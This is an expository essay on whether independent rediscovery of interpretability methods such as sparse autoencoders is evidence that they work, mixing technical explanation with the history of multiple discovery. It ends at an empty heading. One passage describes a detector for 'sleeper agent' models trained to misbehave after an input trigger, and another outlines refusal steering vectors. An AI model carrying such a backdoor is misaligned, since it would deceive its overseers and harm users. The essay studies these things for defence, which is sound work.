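# When independent convergence on an interpretability method counts as evidence that it works

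## Interpretability methods, rediscovery and the meanings of "it works"

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network, as distinct from what the network outputs. It is needed because nobody writes the algorithm a network uses, and in most cases nobody understands it. Developers design a training process, which adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the network performs its task. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces. Where a person would add and carry, the network used a procedure built on Fourier transforms, which researchers understood only in retrospect.

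Mechanistic interpretability looks for the internal mechanisms behind a network's behaviour. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding as the ability to use knowledge of those mechanisms to predict what the network will do, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach another practical goal, such as controlling it more precisely. Much of the interest comes from AI safety, where people hope to detect deception or hidden capabilities that behavioural tests would miss.

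Several interpretability methods have been discovered more than once. When two groups publish nearly the same technique at nearly the same time, each is encouraged by the other's work. Whether that encouragement is justified depends on what the technique does, how the two groups arrived at it, and what they mean by saying that it works.

### Features and superposition

A neural network processes its input in layers of units called neurons. For a given input, each neuron takes a numerical value, called its activation. The activations of a layer with 500 neurons form a list of 500 numbers, which one can picture as a point, or an arrow, in a space of 500 dimensions.

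Neurons in artificial networks and in brains often respond to several things that have no obvious connection, and researchers call such neurons polysemantic. Interpretability work has therefore moved from single neurons to features. A feature is a direction or pattern in the activations that researchers take to stand for a concept, such as the colour blue or an apostrophe. The word causes some confusion because, as Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, it sometimes refers to the component inside the network and sometimes to the property of the input that the component represents. Philosophers call the component the vehicle and the property the content. Two groups could agree that a network represents positive sentiment but disagree about which direction carries it.

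The usual explanation for why a network mixes concepts together in its neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores many more features than it has neurons. In a 500-dimensional space, at most 500 directions can be exactly perpendicular, but far more can be nearly perpendicular. If features lie along nearly perpendicular directions, the network can keep them approximately separate, and each neuron will take part in many of them.

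Superposition is still a hypothesis. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that polysemantic neurons can arise even when a network has enough neurons for all its features, and that the methods superposition inspired can find interpretable features where there is no superposition. So two groups that both start from superposition share an unproven premise.

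### Four methods

The sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small second network that researchers train on the activations of the first. Its job is to rewrite each set of activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary, which it learns as it goes. Write h for the activations at some point in the network. The autoencoder computes

z = ReLU(Wh + b), and then ĥ = Dz.

The matrix W and the offset b turn the activations into a longer list of numbers, z, and the ReLU function sets every negative entry to zero. Each entry of z says how strongly one feature is present. The columns of D are the features themselves, often several times as many as h has dimensions, and ĥ is the attempted reconstruction of h. Training adjusts W, b and D to make the following quantity small, on average, over a large body of text:

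loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁.

The term ‖h − ĥ‖² is the reconstruction error. The term ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of z, a penalty that pushes most of them to zero. Researchers use it instead of the number of active features because that count changes in jumps, which leaves the training procedure no slope to follow. The coefficient λ sets the trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity. Researchers usually fix the length of each column of D at one, because otherwise the autoencoder could lower the penalty without using fewer features, by shrinking z and lengthening the columns to compensate.

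After training, a person or a language model reads the passages on which a feature is most active and labels the feature. The training loss rewards accurate and sparse reconstruction and has no term for meaning. Researchers hope that the features that achieve this will also be ones the network uses.

A linear probe tests for a concept that the researcher has already chosen, such as sentiment. The researcher records the network's activations h on sentences labelled positive or negative, then fits a simple classifier, ŷ = g(Wh + b), that predicts the label from the activations (g converts the raw score into a prediction). If the classifier does well on new sentences, the activations contain information about sentiment. This doesn't show that the network uses that information, since a network can carry information that no later layer reads.

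A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a network's activations, while it runs, to change its behavior. A common way to compute a steering vector v for refusal is to take the average activations on requests the network refuses and subtract the average on matched requests it complies with. Replacing the activations h with h + αv should make refusal more likely when α is positive and less likely when α is negative, and the size of α sets the strength of the intervention.

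Activation patching tests whether a particular component matters to a particular behaviour. The researcher runs the network on two inputs that differ in one respect, say the name of a city, and repeats the run on the original input with the component's activations swapped for those from the altered one. Everything downstream proceeds as normal. The effect of the component is

s = M(original run) − M(patched run),

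where M is some measure of performance, such as the gap between the network's scores for the right answer and a wrong one. A large s means that the swap changed the behaviour. Patching and steering both interfere with the computation, which is why they can supply evidence about causes. Probes and autoencoders, on their own, only read it.

### Three uses of the word convergence

Convergence here means that two or more research groups arrive at the same or nearly the same method or result. Interpretability researchers also describe two other things as convergence, or as something very like it, and the three are easy to confuse.

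A method may give the same output when a researcher runs it again. A number called the random seed determines the random choices made in training an autoencoder, such as the starting values of its weights. Seed stability is the agreement between runs that differ only in their seed, and it is rather poor for sparse autoencoders. Barez and colleagues report that often fewer than half of the features stay the same from one seed to the next, though common and semantically clear features tend to survive. Coarser structure may be more stable than individual features. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, cite work in which individual features changed between runs while the subspaces they jointly occupied stayed much the same.

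Different networks may also learn the same things, which researchers call universality. In its weak form, independently trained networks arrive at similar algorithms, and in its strong form their internal representations also become alike. The weak form has decent support from recurring attention patterns, features and circuits (sets of connected components that together produce some behaviour). The evidence for the strong form rests mostly on similarity measures that recent studies have found fragile.

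What agreement between groups shows depends on how much features vary across seeds and across networks. Suppose two groups train autoencoders on the same network and find half their features in common. To judge whether that is a lot, it would help to know how many features one group's own autoencoders share when only the seed changes. Now suppose the groups study different networks and both find a feature for Arabic text. If networks generally learn such a feature, a working method should find it in both. If they generally don't, something else produced the match, and the groups' shared procedure is an obvious possible cause.

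### Rediscovery as replication

In 2023 a team that included Robert Huben and a team at the AI company Anthropic each published a study applying sparse autoencoders to language models. The studies used different models and examined different parts of them. Huben wrote a comparison of the two soon afterwards. He believed that both teams had been pleasantly surprised to learn of each other's work, which he described as "serving as a form of replication". In the same passage he noted that both had followed an earlier report by other researchers.

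A closer match came in December 2024. Ordinary sparse autoencoders suffer from feature absorption, in which a general feature fails to activate on some of its cases because more specific features cover them. A feature for words beginning with E, for example, may not activate on "elephant" because a separate elephant feature does. Noa Nabeshima proposed a remedy in *matryoshka sparse autoencoders*, which trains several dictionaries at once, nested like Russian dolls. The smallest must reconstruct the activations on its own, which keeps its features general. About a week later, Bart Bussmann, Patrick Leask and Neel Nanda published the same idea under the same name. They said they had worked independently and in parallel, and called the coincidence "a natural replication in both directions". The two efforts then merged, and Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues presented the method at a leading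 machine-learning conference in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025).

Researchers have greeted agreement over results in the same way. OthelloGPT, a small network that plays the board game Othello, is a popular test case because the true state of the board is always known. When Huben posted an analysis of sparse autoencoders trained on one such network, a member of another group replied that they had tried the same thing on the original OthelloGPT and found "extremely similar results", adding, "It's very nice to see independent efforts converge to the same findings!" Huben's side welcomed the confirmation. The other group had not written up its work and joked that now it would not have to, but received the sensible suggestion that it at least publish a list of the differences.

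These were informal forum comments, but the same idea appears in more considered work. Barez and colleagues advise researchers to try several variants of the sparse autoencoder, arguing that findings consistent across variants are stronger evidence. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues more broadly that if robust interpretations are generally faithful to the network, different ones should reveal common themes. People want to infer the reverse, that common themes show faithfulness, but that needs a further argument. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) separates the question of whether methods agree with one another from the probably harder question of whether any of them recovers the true underlying factors.

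The opposing worry is that a method may produce convincing explanations where there is nothing to explain. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects cases in which standard methods did this on networks with random weights. If two groups invent the same faulty method, they will agree, but nobody will learn anything about a trained network from their agreement.

### Four claims

Part of the disagreement is over what a second group is supposed to have confirmed. "It works" can mean at least four things, here in rough order from weak to strong:

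1. The reproducibility claim: other researchers can obtain the same result.
2. The trained-network claim: the output reflects what the network learned in training and is not an artefact, that is, a product of the procedure itself.
3. The causal claim: the output identifies something that causes the network's behaviour.
4. The usefulness claim: the method does a practical job better than simpler methods do.

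Whether a result has been reproduced depends on what counts as the same result. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) describes an automated system that reruns interpretability studies and checks their conclusions. In one case the rerun found a circuit that overlapped with the original, but its score for how well the circuit matched the network's behaviour was 0.72, compared with 0.66 in the study, and the gap appeared in all three evaluation runs. A reader who cares about which components are in the circuit may call that a success, while one who cares about the score will want to know why it differs, even though the new score is better. What a reproduction shows also depends on how much the second party knows about the original study. *Mechanist* (2026), which presents an AI system for interpretability research, tested systems on claims from 16 recent papers, giving them only the claim to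 be reproduced and withholding the paper and its code. Success under those conditions means more than success with the original code, because the system has to design its own experiment.

Reproducibility is the weakest of the four claims because errors can be reproducible too. The dead salmon in the title quoted above was a real fish that researchers put in an MRI scanner in 2009. They showed it photographs of people in social situations and found areas of its brain that appeared to respond. They had run many statistical tests without correcting for the number of tests, as standard analyses of the time allowed, and with so many tests some will come out positive by chance. Another laboratory using the same statistics on another salmon could well have found active areas too.

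The trained-network claim rules out this sort of result. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* includes a computational version of the dead salmon, a language model called BERT with entirely random weights, which had learned nothing. When the model was given 300 sentences from film reviews, a simple probe on its activations could still predict, with some success, whether a review was positive or negative. This is possible because random weights scramble the words of a review without erasing them, and a probe can learn to pick out the ones that indicate sentiment. The same accuracy on a trained BERT would therefore not show that training had taught the network about sentiment. The remedy, which the paper calls a low bar, is to run the method on both the trained network and a randomised copy, and to attribute only the difference to training.

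A method can meet that standard and still fail to find a cause. Hu and colleagues distinguish three claims that reports of results tend to blur: that information is present in the network, that the network uses it, and that a given component plays a specific role in using it. A probe establishes that information is present. An intervention such as patching can go further and establish that a component makes a difference, though the component's role may remain unclear. That role is hard to determine because networks, like brains, respond to interference. When researchers disable some of a language model's attention heads (the components that move information between words), later components partly make up for the loss. Neuroscientists met a similar problem in zebra finches. Temporarily silencing one brain region disrupts the bird's song at once, while permanent damage to the same region causes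 a deficit from which the bird recovers.

Patching can also mislead in the other direction. *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) warns that a measurable effect may travel along a dormant or parallel pathway that the network does not rely on when left alone. Barez and colleagues therefore ask for several tests together. Removing the component should damage the behaviour (necessity), leaving only the component active should preserve it (sufficiency), and unrelated behaviours should stay unchanged (specificity). Few circuits pass cleanly, and Barez and colleagues report that a typical one explains 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the behaviour.

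None of this requires a single correct way to divide a network into parts. Williams and colleagues doubt there is one, and note that biologists explain the same organism in terms of organs, cells or molecules, depending on what they want to know. On that view, two groups could publish different decompositions of the same network and both be right about causes. Their disagreement would be weaker evidence against a method than it first appears, and agreement might show only that they had chosen the same level of description.

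Unlike the other claims, the claim that a method is useful requires comparing it with a baseline, which is a simpler method or a meaningless control. A method's success means little unless it beats that baseline, and Barez and colleagues complain that many proposed methods lack an adequate one. Usefulness also depends on the task, because a method may be good at one, such as editing a network's behaviour, and poor at another, such as predicting that behaviour or spotting a dangerous input.

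A method can satisfy a later one of the four claims without satisfying those before it. The survey by Barez and colleagues describes a detector for "sleeper agents", language models that researchers had trained to behave well until a trigger appears in the input and badly afterwards. The detector was a direction in the activations, computed from the difference between a few contrasting prompts, such as a model answering yes or no when asked whether it is doing something dangerous. It scored above 99 per cent at separating triggered from ordinary inputs, on a standard measure where guessing gives 50. That is a strong result for someone who wants an alarm, whether or not the direction helps cause the bad behaviour.

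## Why several groups arrive at the same method at once

Sociologists and historians have been explaining simultaneous discovery for well over a century. Most wanted to know what drives science forward, and assumed that the discoveries were correct. Someone judging a convergence in interpretability can't assume that, but can still use the explanations, because how strongly two groups' agreement supports a method depends a good deal on what caused it.

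In *English Men of Science*, the Victorian scientist Galton wrote that when people who don't know of each other's work make the same discovery, they must have drawn on "a common but hidden source", since chance could not produce such coincidences. Later writers have mostly agreed that there is a common source, but several have disputed his claim that chance could not produce the coincidences.

### The problem had become solvable

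In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published "Are Inventions Inevitable?", which lists about 150 discoveries and inventions that more than one person made independently. The list includes calculus (Newton and Leibniz), natural selection (Darwin and Wallace) and the telephone (Bell and Gray). They concluded that inventions are close to inevitable. Inventors build from existing parts, so once the parts are available and enough people want the result, someone will put them together, and often several people will.

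The sociologist Robert Merton called discoveries that several people make independently "multiples" and discoveries made only once "singletons". In 1961 he hypothesized that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples", a line quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, a commentary on his paper. If so, singletons are the cases that need explaining. Part of his evidence was that many of Henry Cavendish's discoveries remained unknown after his death until other scientists made them again. Another part, as the historian John Hedley Brooke recounts, was that scientists worry about priority and behave as if someone else is about to make their discovery first. Merton thought they were usually right, and that many discoveries are singletons only because the first publication forestalled the others.

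This leaves some room for genius. Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, describes a genius as someone whose discoveries other people would eventually have made, though it would have taken many of them.

A hypothesis is hard to refute if it treats every discovery made by one person as one that others would have made had they not been forestalled. Merton seems to have known this, since he called the hypothesis "apparently incorrigible" in a passage that *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (2014) quotes. By 1963 he had added that discoveries are inevitable only under certain conditions. Those conditions remain poorly identified, because nobody knows how many scientists of what ability must work on a problem before a solution becomes likely.

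Sparse autoencoders fit this account well. By 2023 researchers had capable language models whose activations they could record, the superposition hypothesis gave them a reason to look for more features than neurons, and an earlier report had pointed to the technique. It would have been surprising if only one group had tried it. But all three conditions would have been in place whether or not the models use the features that autoencoders find.

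### Chance among many attempts

The historian of science Derek de Solla Price offered a more deflationary explanation in 1963. Imagine a thousand apples on a tree and a thousand blindfolded men, each of whom reaches up and takes hold of one. Some apples will end up with several hands on them and others with none, although nobody has influenced anybody else. If people come upon possible discoveries in this way, and μ is the average number of finders per discovery, then the probability that exactly k people make a given discovery is

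P(k) = μᵏe^(−μ) / k!

The number of hands on each apple follows a Poisson distribution. With a mean of μ = 1, about 368 of the thousand apples have no hand on them, 368 have one, and 264 have two or more. Merton happened to have collected 264 multiple discoveries as well, and he counted the discoverers of each, so we can compare his figures directly with the prediction.

| Number of discoverers | Multiples in Merton's 1961 collection | Prediction with μ = 1 |
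|---|---|---|
| 2 | 179 | 184 |
| 3 | 51 | 61 |
| 4 | 17 | 15 |
| 5 or more | 17 | 4 |

The match is close except in the last row. The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton reports in *Abstracts 1-199*, a collection of summaries of his own papers, that the Poisson distribution predicts almost all the variation in Merton's data and in Ogburn and Thomas's. In 1979 he tested three theories on 579 multiples and 789 scientists and inventors. The chance theory did best, the theory that discoveries are products of their time came second, and the theory of individual genius came last.

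If Simonton is right, discovery is much less inevitable than Merton thought. The formula that predicts the multiples also predicts that over a third of possible discoveries are never made. Simonton calls these nulltons. Nobody can observe a nullton, so the figure is an uncertain extrapolation from the discoveries people did make. Simonton ran computer simulations of six models with different assumptions, for instance about whether scientists hear of each other's successes and failures. All six gave the same distribution of multiples, but their predictions about nulltons differed, so a good fit to the record of multiples doesn't show how inevitable discovery is.

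More recent work has looked at the tail of the distribution, where the table shows the poorest match. Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, started from over 40 million journal articles and looked for papers that had displaced the work they built on. Their measure is

D = (Nᵢ − Nⱼ) / (Nᵢ + Nⱼ + Nₖ),

where Nᵢ counts the later papers that cite only the paper in question, Nⱼ those that cite both it and its references, and Nₖ those that cite only its references. A high D means that later researchers cite the paper and no longer bother with its predecessors. Li and colleagues took 12,564 papers with at least 100 citations and a D above 0.2, and treated those that had displaced the same most-cited reference as versions of one discovery. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church, for example, both built on Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems.

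The number of papers per discovery had a long tail, with far more large clusters than a Poisson distribution would produce. Li and colleagues found the same pattern in Merton's 264 cases, in 1,434 cases collected by Simonton, and in 880 from a database of protein structures. They conclude that multiple discoveries are not independent events, but that Merton was right that discoveries are inevitable.

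The long tail is good evidence against the simplest chance model, but it doesn't show that discoverers influenced one another, because it would also appear if some problems attracted more people than others. Suppose everyone works in isolation, and half of all possible discoveries have an average of 0.2 finders while the other half have 1.8. The overall average is still one, but the share of multiples with five or more finders rises from 1.4 to 6.6 per cent.

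There are also reasons to doubt that all the clusters are multiples. Li and colleagues show that a displacing paper and its main reference share a field 62 per cent of the time, against 1.5 per cent for random pairs. But there are only 292 fields, and two papers in the same field can supersede the same predecessor with quite different findings. Citations are also a poor record of private contact. Li and colleagues present the double helix as an independent proposal by Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling as well as by James Watson and Francis Crick, although Watson and Crick had seen results from Franklin's work. A procedure that finds multiples through a shared reference can also only find groups with a source in common, so it provides limited evidence of independence.

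Chance can also explain why discoveries coincide in time. In *Busses Come In Threes, Why Do Proofs Come In Two's?*, the computer scientist Richard Lipton (2011) puzzled over theorems that stay unproved for decades until two people prove them in the same year. His colleague Ken Regan proposed a model. If one expects λ further people to find a proof over a period T, and news of the first proof takes a time u to spread, the chance of a second independent proof before the news arrives is 1 − e^(−λu/T). With λ = 0.5, T = 10 years and u = 3 months, this is about 1.2 per cent. If news takes a year to spread and the typical wait for a proof is 25 years, it is about 4 per cent. Lipton still thought that coincidences among the big results in his field were more common than that.

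The birthday paradox is useful for judging a coincidence that nobody specified in advance. Suppose twenty groups are trying to improve the sparse autoencoder, and each picks one of a hundred equally promising modifications at random. The chance that at least two groups pick the same one is about 87 per cent. Any given pair has only a 1 per cent chance of matching, so two groups that match will be surprised, but someone following the whole field should expect a match somewhere.

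### Shared attention, tools and training

Other readers of Lipton's post rejected the assumption that the provers are independent, which the mathematician Timothy Gowers called "obviously wrong". Gowers argued that problems change from hopeless to reasonable because other people's results improve the available tools, which everyone gets at about the same time. Only one person proved the Poincaré conjecture, but earlier work by Richard Hamilton had made it much easier to prove, which raised the chance that several people would prove it.

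A reader in the same discussion gave an example. Within a few days in the autumn of 1984, the editors of a mathematics journal received four announcements of the same result, a new polynomial that helps to tell knots apart. The editors were satisfied that the four groups had worked completely independently, but all four had been inspired by recent work by Vaughan Jones. The reader added that mathematicians could easily have found the polynomial in the 1960s. If so, the problem had been solvable for some twenty years, and several groups solved it in 1984 because Jones's work had given them a reason to look.

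Wars come closer to an experiment, because they cut scientists off from one another. In *How common is independent discovery?*, Clancy describes a study by Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger of science during the First World War, when journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late and international conferences largely stopped. The share of citations to work from the other side fell by 85 per cent. Before the war, the titles of American papers were about as similar to the closest German titles as to the closest American ones. From 1914, their similarity to titles from the Central Powers fell each year until the war ended.

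The Cold War separated mathematicians for longer. Clancy quotes the American mathematician Persi Diaconis, who was stuck on a problem for twenty years and asked everyone in America who might know the answer. After the Iron Curtain fell, he learned that Soviet mathematicians had done a great deal of work on such problems.

These cases are evidence against the strong claim that existing knowledge makes particular discoveries inevitable. In 1914 both sides had the same knowledge, and if that alone determined what people discovered next, we would expect their work to have stayed similar for longer. The evidence is imperfect, since titles show what people studied but not what they concluded, and governments at war may ask their scientists for different work. Still, groups seem to converge partly because they keep reading the same literature.

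Merton likewise described scientists who make the same discovery far apart as "responding to much the same social and intellectual forces". He also observed that leading scientists tend to care more about the opinions of their peers around the world than those of local colleagues. If so, the distance between groups is weak evidence that they worked independently, especially for the best groups. Two interpretability teams on different continents may have read the same papers that month, downloaded the same open model and worried about the same flaw in sparse autoencoders.

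### How often it happens

Famous cases show only that independent discovery is possible. Estimating how common it is requires a set of ideas in which to count independent discoveries, and Clancy reviews several attempts to find such a set.

The sociologist Warren Hagstrom surveyed 1,947 academics in 1966. Sixty-three per cent said that someone had anticipated their work at least once in their careers, and 1.2 per cent said it had already happened to their current project. If the average respondent was halfway through a project, the risk of being anticipated over a whole project was about 2.5 per cent.

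Hill and Stein obtained a similar figure without relying on memory. Structural biologists determine the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and deposit them in a shared database, usually in confidence and before publication. The deposits show when two teams were working on the same or a closely related protein without either having seen the other's result. Between 1999 and 2017 this happened for 2.9 per cent of proteins. In evolutionary medicine, Painter and colleagues looked for new technical terms that later papers went on to use, and found that 197 of 3,488 (5.6 per cent) had appeared in more than one paper in the same year. This count includes authors who used their own new term twice.

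Other methods give much lower rates. Bikard searched the medical literature for pairs of papers that later authors habitually cite together, in the same brackets, and found 10,927 pairs in a database of 29.3 million papers. This suggests a rate of a few hundredths of one per cent, but the true rate is higher because a pair could qualify only if both papers had at least five citations and enough of the papers citing them were available in full text. Until 2013, the American patent office held a formal proceeding when two applicants claimed the same invention, and it decided 1,329 such cases between 1998 and 2014. Even if every case was a genuine coincidence, the rate would be only about 0.02 per cent of successful applications.

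Clancy calculates that if an abandoned idea has a 2 to 3 per cent chance each year of being published by someone else, there is a 54 to 67 per cent chance that nobody will have published it after twenty years. This assumes that the yearly chance is constant and the same for all ideas. Clancy concludes that independent discovery is relatively common for ideas that people can see will be important, and uncommon for the rest. This is consistent with the long tail, and with the idea that attention varies from problem to problem.

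No single background rate of simultaneous discovery applies to interpretability. How surprising it was that two groups published matryoshka sparse autoencoders within about a week depends partly on how many people were trying to fix feature absorption in late 2024. The coincidence is striking if only a handful were, but much less so if many researchers had the flaw in mind.

### Does a multiple confirm the discovery?

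These studies don't address whether what the groups found was true, but Merton did. When research funders in the 1960s worried about wasteful duplication, he replied that some duplication is useful. He argued that multiple discoveries protect science from error, as redundancy protects an engineered system, so there is "safety as well as truth in numbers". They also make other scientists more likely to notice a discovery. He wrote that they "confirm the truth of the discovery" too, although he added in parentheses that people have sometimes reached errors independently.

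Anyone who treats a multiple discovery as confirmation needs to know how often independent groups make the same error. Merton gives no estimate, and his collection of multiple discoveries couldn't have supplied one. People who compile such lists look for successful discoveries in histories of what science has kept, so they rarely include cases where two people made the same mistake.

Strong research groups can independently make the same mistake. In 1951 Watson and Crick built a model of DNA with three intertwined strands and their backbones on the inside, then abandoned it when Franklin pointed out what was wrong. In 1953 Linus Pauling and Robert Corey proposed a structure with the same two features, apparently without copying the earlier model.

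Merton's claim about truth is also in tension with his remark that distant scientists respond to the same forces. If those forces are strong enough to make a discovery inevitable, a second group's arrival is expected, and the important question is whether the group would have reached the same conclusion had it been false. A widely shared false assumption can make an error as inevitable as a discovery. But if the forces include careful experiments that would have come out differently had the conclusion been false, the second arrival is evidence for it. A later section quantifies this comparison between the true and false cases.

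This suggests that Merton's claim depends on how good a field's tests are. Scientists normally test an idea before they publish it, and where the tests are good, most of the pressures that push groups towards the same conclusion also push them towards the truth. A multiple in such a field is usually a confirmation, but only because of the tests, so the same amount of agreement shows less in a field with weak tests. The comparison with engineering has the same limit, because sending a message twice guards against noise on the line but not against the sender's own mistakes.

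Comte, Engels and Einstein were among the many people who noticed multiple discovery before Merton, and he remarked that the hypothesis was "confirmed by its own history". He was right, but only because each independent rediscovery of the hypothesis is an example of what it describes. Claims about neural networks can't gain support in this way.

### The N-ray episode

A notorious case of many scientists confirming an error began in 1903, when René Blondlot, a physicist at the University of Nancy, announced a new kind of radiation that he called N-rays. He detected them by eye. A small electric spark seemed to brighten very slightly when the rays fell on it, and the phosphorescent screens he used later seemed to glow a little more.

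According to the American Physical Society's (APS) *September 1904*, many other scientists, most of them French, reported seeing N-rays within months. About 120 scientists besides Blondlot claimed to have detected them. MIT Libraries (2011) put the literature at nearly 300 articles by 1906, of which, according to APS, Blondlot wrote 26. Researchers reported detailed properties, such as that the rays passed through wood and metal but not water. Augustin Charpentier thought that the human body gave them off, even after death.

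Many others who repeated Blondlot's N-ray experiments saw nothing. In 1904 the American physicist Robert Wood visited Blondlot's laboratory and, during one demonstration, secretly removed a prism that the experiment depended on, but Blondlot went on reporting N-rays.

The confirming laboratories all relied on the same kind of detector, a person in a dark room who looked for a tiny change in a faint light and knew when to expect it. An observer in that position can easily see a change that isn't there, and a hundred such observers can make the same mistake as easily as one. They seemed to provide a hundred separate tests, but in effect they repeated the same flawed test.

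N-rays were not a true multiple discovery, because the other laboratories had heard of Blondlot's claim before they looked. They were more like researchers trying out a published interpretability method than groups inventing one independently. But groups that have never heard of each other can still rely on the same kind of faulty detector. In interpretability, one example may be labelling features by reading the text that activates them, since a determined reader can find a theme in most collections of text.

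### Whether it was the same discovery

Some historians doubt that simultaneous discoveries are as common as they look, because someone has to judge whether two discoveries were the same. In 1959 Thomas Kuhn examined twelve scientists whom historians credit with discovering the conservation of energy, more or less independently, between about 1830 and 1850. They worked on different problems, some on steam engines and others on the heat of the body, and made rather different claims. Only someone who already knew the finished principle could conclude that all twelve had discovered it.

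The sociologist Augustine Brannigan argued in 1981 that scientific communities confer the status of "discovery". One example was Gregor Mendel's 1866 paper, which his contemporaries read as a contribution to the study of plant hybrids. It became the founding discovery of genetics in 1900, when several botanists with similar results were sorting out who had been first. Simon Schaffer argued in 1986 that disciplines in general choose their discoveries and discoverers in retrospect.

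*Multiple Discovery*, an encyclopedia article (Ione, 1999), gives the usual definition of a multiple as the independent expression of a "similar" theory, form, model or invention. Almost any two things are similar under a broad enough description, so anyone who counts multiples can get more of them by describing discoveries more vaguely.

One remedy is to state a criterion before counting rediscoveries. *Re-inventing Willis*, a survey of mathematical models that people have invented repeatedly, counts a rediscovery only when someone reaches the same result in the same way. It therefore treats two well-known models, by Udny Yule and Herbert Simon, as separate inventions because their mathematics differs. Even under this rule, almost everything in the survey has more than one inventor. For example, the branching process models how a population grows or dies out when each member leaves a random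 number of descendants. It first appeared in the 1840s, and people reinvented it at least six times over the next hundred years.

The judgement that several groups have found the same thing does not always come long afterwards. In 1984, editors who received four papers on knots saw within days that all four had reached the same result, though by different approaches. Kuhn's point is a reason to be wary of loose descriptions, but it does not rule out cases like this one.

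Interpretability methods are easier to compare than nineteenth-century ideas about energy, because one can compare two loss functions or two programs directly. The two versions of the matryoshka autoencoder count as the same method even by a strict standard. The two sparse autoencoder studies of 2023 agree at a more general level. They used the same technique on different models, and whether they also reached the same result depends on how broadly one describes their findings.

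### When the discovery is a method

Nearly all the classic cases concern facts, theorems or devices that plainly worked. A telephone that doesn't carry a voice has obviously failed, but an interpretability method can run perfectly and produce a list of plausible features even when none of them accurately describes the network.

Some methods come with a proof of how well they perform. *Pity the Scientist Who Discovers the Discovered* (Kolata, 2006) describes researchers who published a randomised rule for choosing among forecasts, then learned that others had found it at least 16 times since the 1950s. None of the finders seems to have realised that the work wasn't new. The rediscoveries strongly suggest that the idea is a natural one, but the proof justifies relying on the rule, and one correct proof would have been enough. Sparse autoencoders have no comparable proof that their features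 are the ones a network uses, so people are tempted to treat rediscoveries as the justification instead.

Groups may agree on the design of a method, the results of testing it, or both. If two groups arrive at the same design, that suggests it was an obvious thing to try, given the problem and the available tools. Evidence that the design works has to come from the tests. A publication usually reports both, and groups are more likely to publish a design that did well in their own tests, so a second paper provides some evidence about how well the method works. How much evidence it provides depends on what the second group tested and whether a bad method could have passed.

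Agreement is also stronger evidence when the groups were working on different problems. Flory arrived at the branching process while studying polymers, and Hawkins and Ulam while studying nuclear chain reactions. Their purposes, data and likely errors were so different that a shared mistake is unlikely to have led them to the same mathematics, and their agreement is good evidence that it is useful. Groups that converge on an interpretability method usually want to fix the same flaw in the same technique and judge the fix by similar scores, so they are more likely to share a mistake.

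The groups may also have taken the idea from the same source. The name "matryoshka autoencoder" suggests this, because two groups might independently think of nesting their dictionaries but are less likely to independently name the method after Russian dolls. Both could have taken the name from Matryoshka representation learning, a technique that machine-learning researchers published in 2022.

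## Tracing whether the groups were independent

Nabeshima and Bussmann's group could truthfully say that they had worked independently even if both drew on that 2022 technique. They meant that neither knew what the other was doing (independence of contact). Anyone who wants to use their agreement as evidence also needs to check for independence of source, meaning that the groups did not draw on the same earlier idea, tool or assumption.

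Groups that had no contact could not have copied each other. They also could not have heard of each other's favourable results and so known what they were supposed to find, as the physicists who confirmed N-rays did. A shared source can still make such groups agree, and it is harder to notice because nobody has done anything that feels like copying.

Agreement between groups counts fully as evidence only if, whether or not the method works, one group's favourable result doesn't make another's more likely. Few pairs of groups in a field as small as interpretability meet that standard in everything they do, so it is more useful to ask which parts of their work were separate. Two groups that borrowed the same idea may still have tested it on different models with their own code, in which case their tests may count as two pieces of evidence even though their shared idea counts as only one.

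### Drawing the family tree

A method's family tree is a dated chart of the reports that led to it, with a line between any two where something passed from one to the other. These are the links to look for.

| What to trace | Where to look | What a link could explain |
|---|---|---|
| First report | Posting dates of forum posts, preprints and code | Which group could have learned from the other |
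| Citations | Reference lists, and the wording around each citation | A shared idea or motive |
| People | Author lists, acknowledgements, mentors, training programmes | Private exchange of ideas and early results |
| Code | Repositories, and credits for borrowed scripts | The same bug in both results |
| Models and data | Descriptions of the experiments | The same quirk of a model or text collection turning up twice |
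| Evaluation | The scores each group reports, and who devised them | A bad method passing both groups' tests |

Dates need to be checked against the original posting. Bussmann and colleagues cite Matryoshka representation learning as a 2024 work, but it first appeared in 2022. A reader who relied on that citation would date Matryoshka representation learning to the same year as the work that built on it.

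Citations record what people knew when they finished writing, which may be more than they knew when they had the idea. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023), one of the two sparse autoencoder studies of that year, cites several papers on making networks sparse during training in its related-work section. A reader had suggested three of those papers after noticing that an early version had no such section, and one of the team replied that almost all the suggestions were new to them. A citation therefore does not prove influence. People also forget where they first heard of something, so a group may have known about work it does not cite.

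Acknowledgements are often more revealing, because researchers use them to thank people they talked to. Researchers seldom mention when they talked or what about, so it helps to ask each group what it had seen of the other's work when it chose its design, ran its main experiments and wrote them up. If both groups used the same AI model to suggest or check experiments, that model belongs on the tree too.

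### Sparse autoencoders

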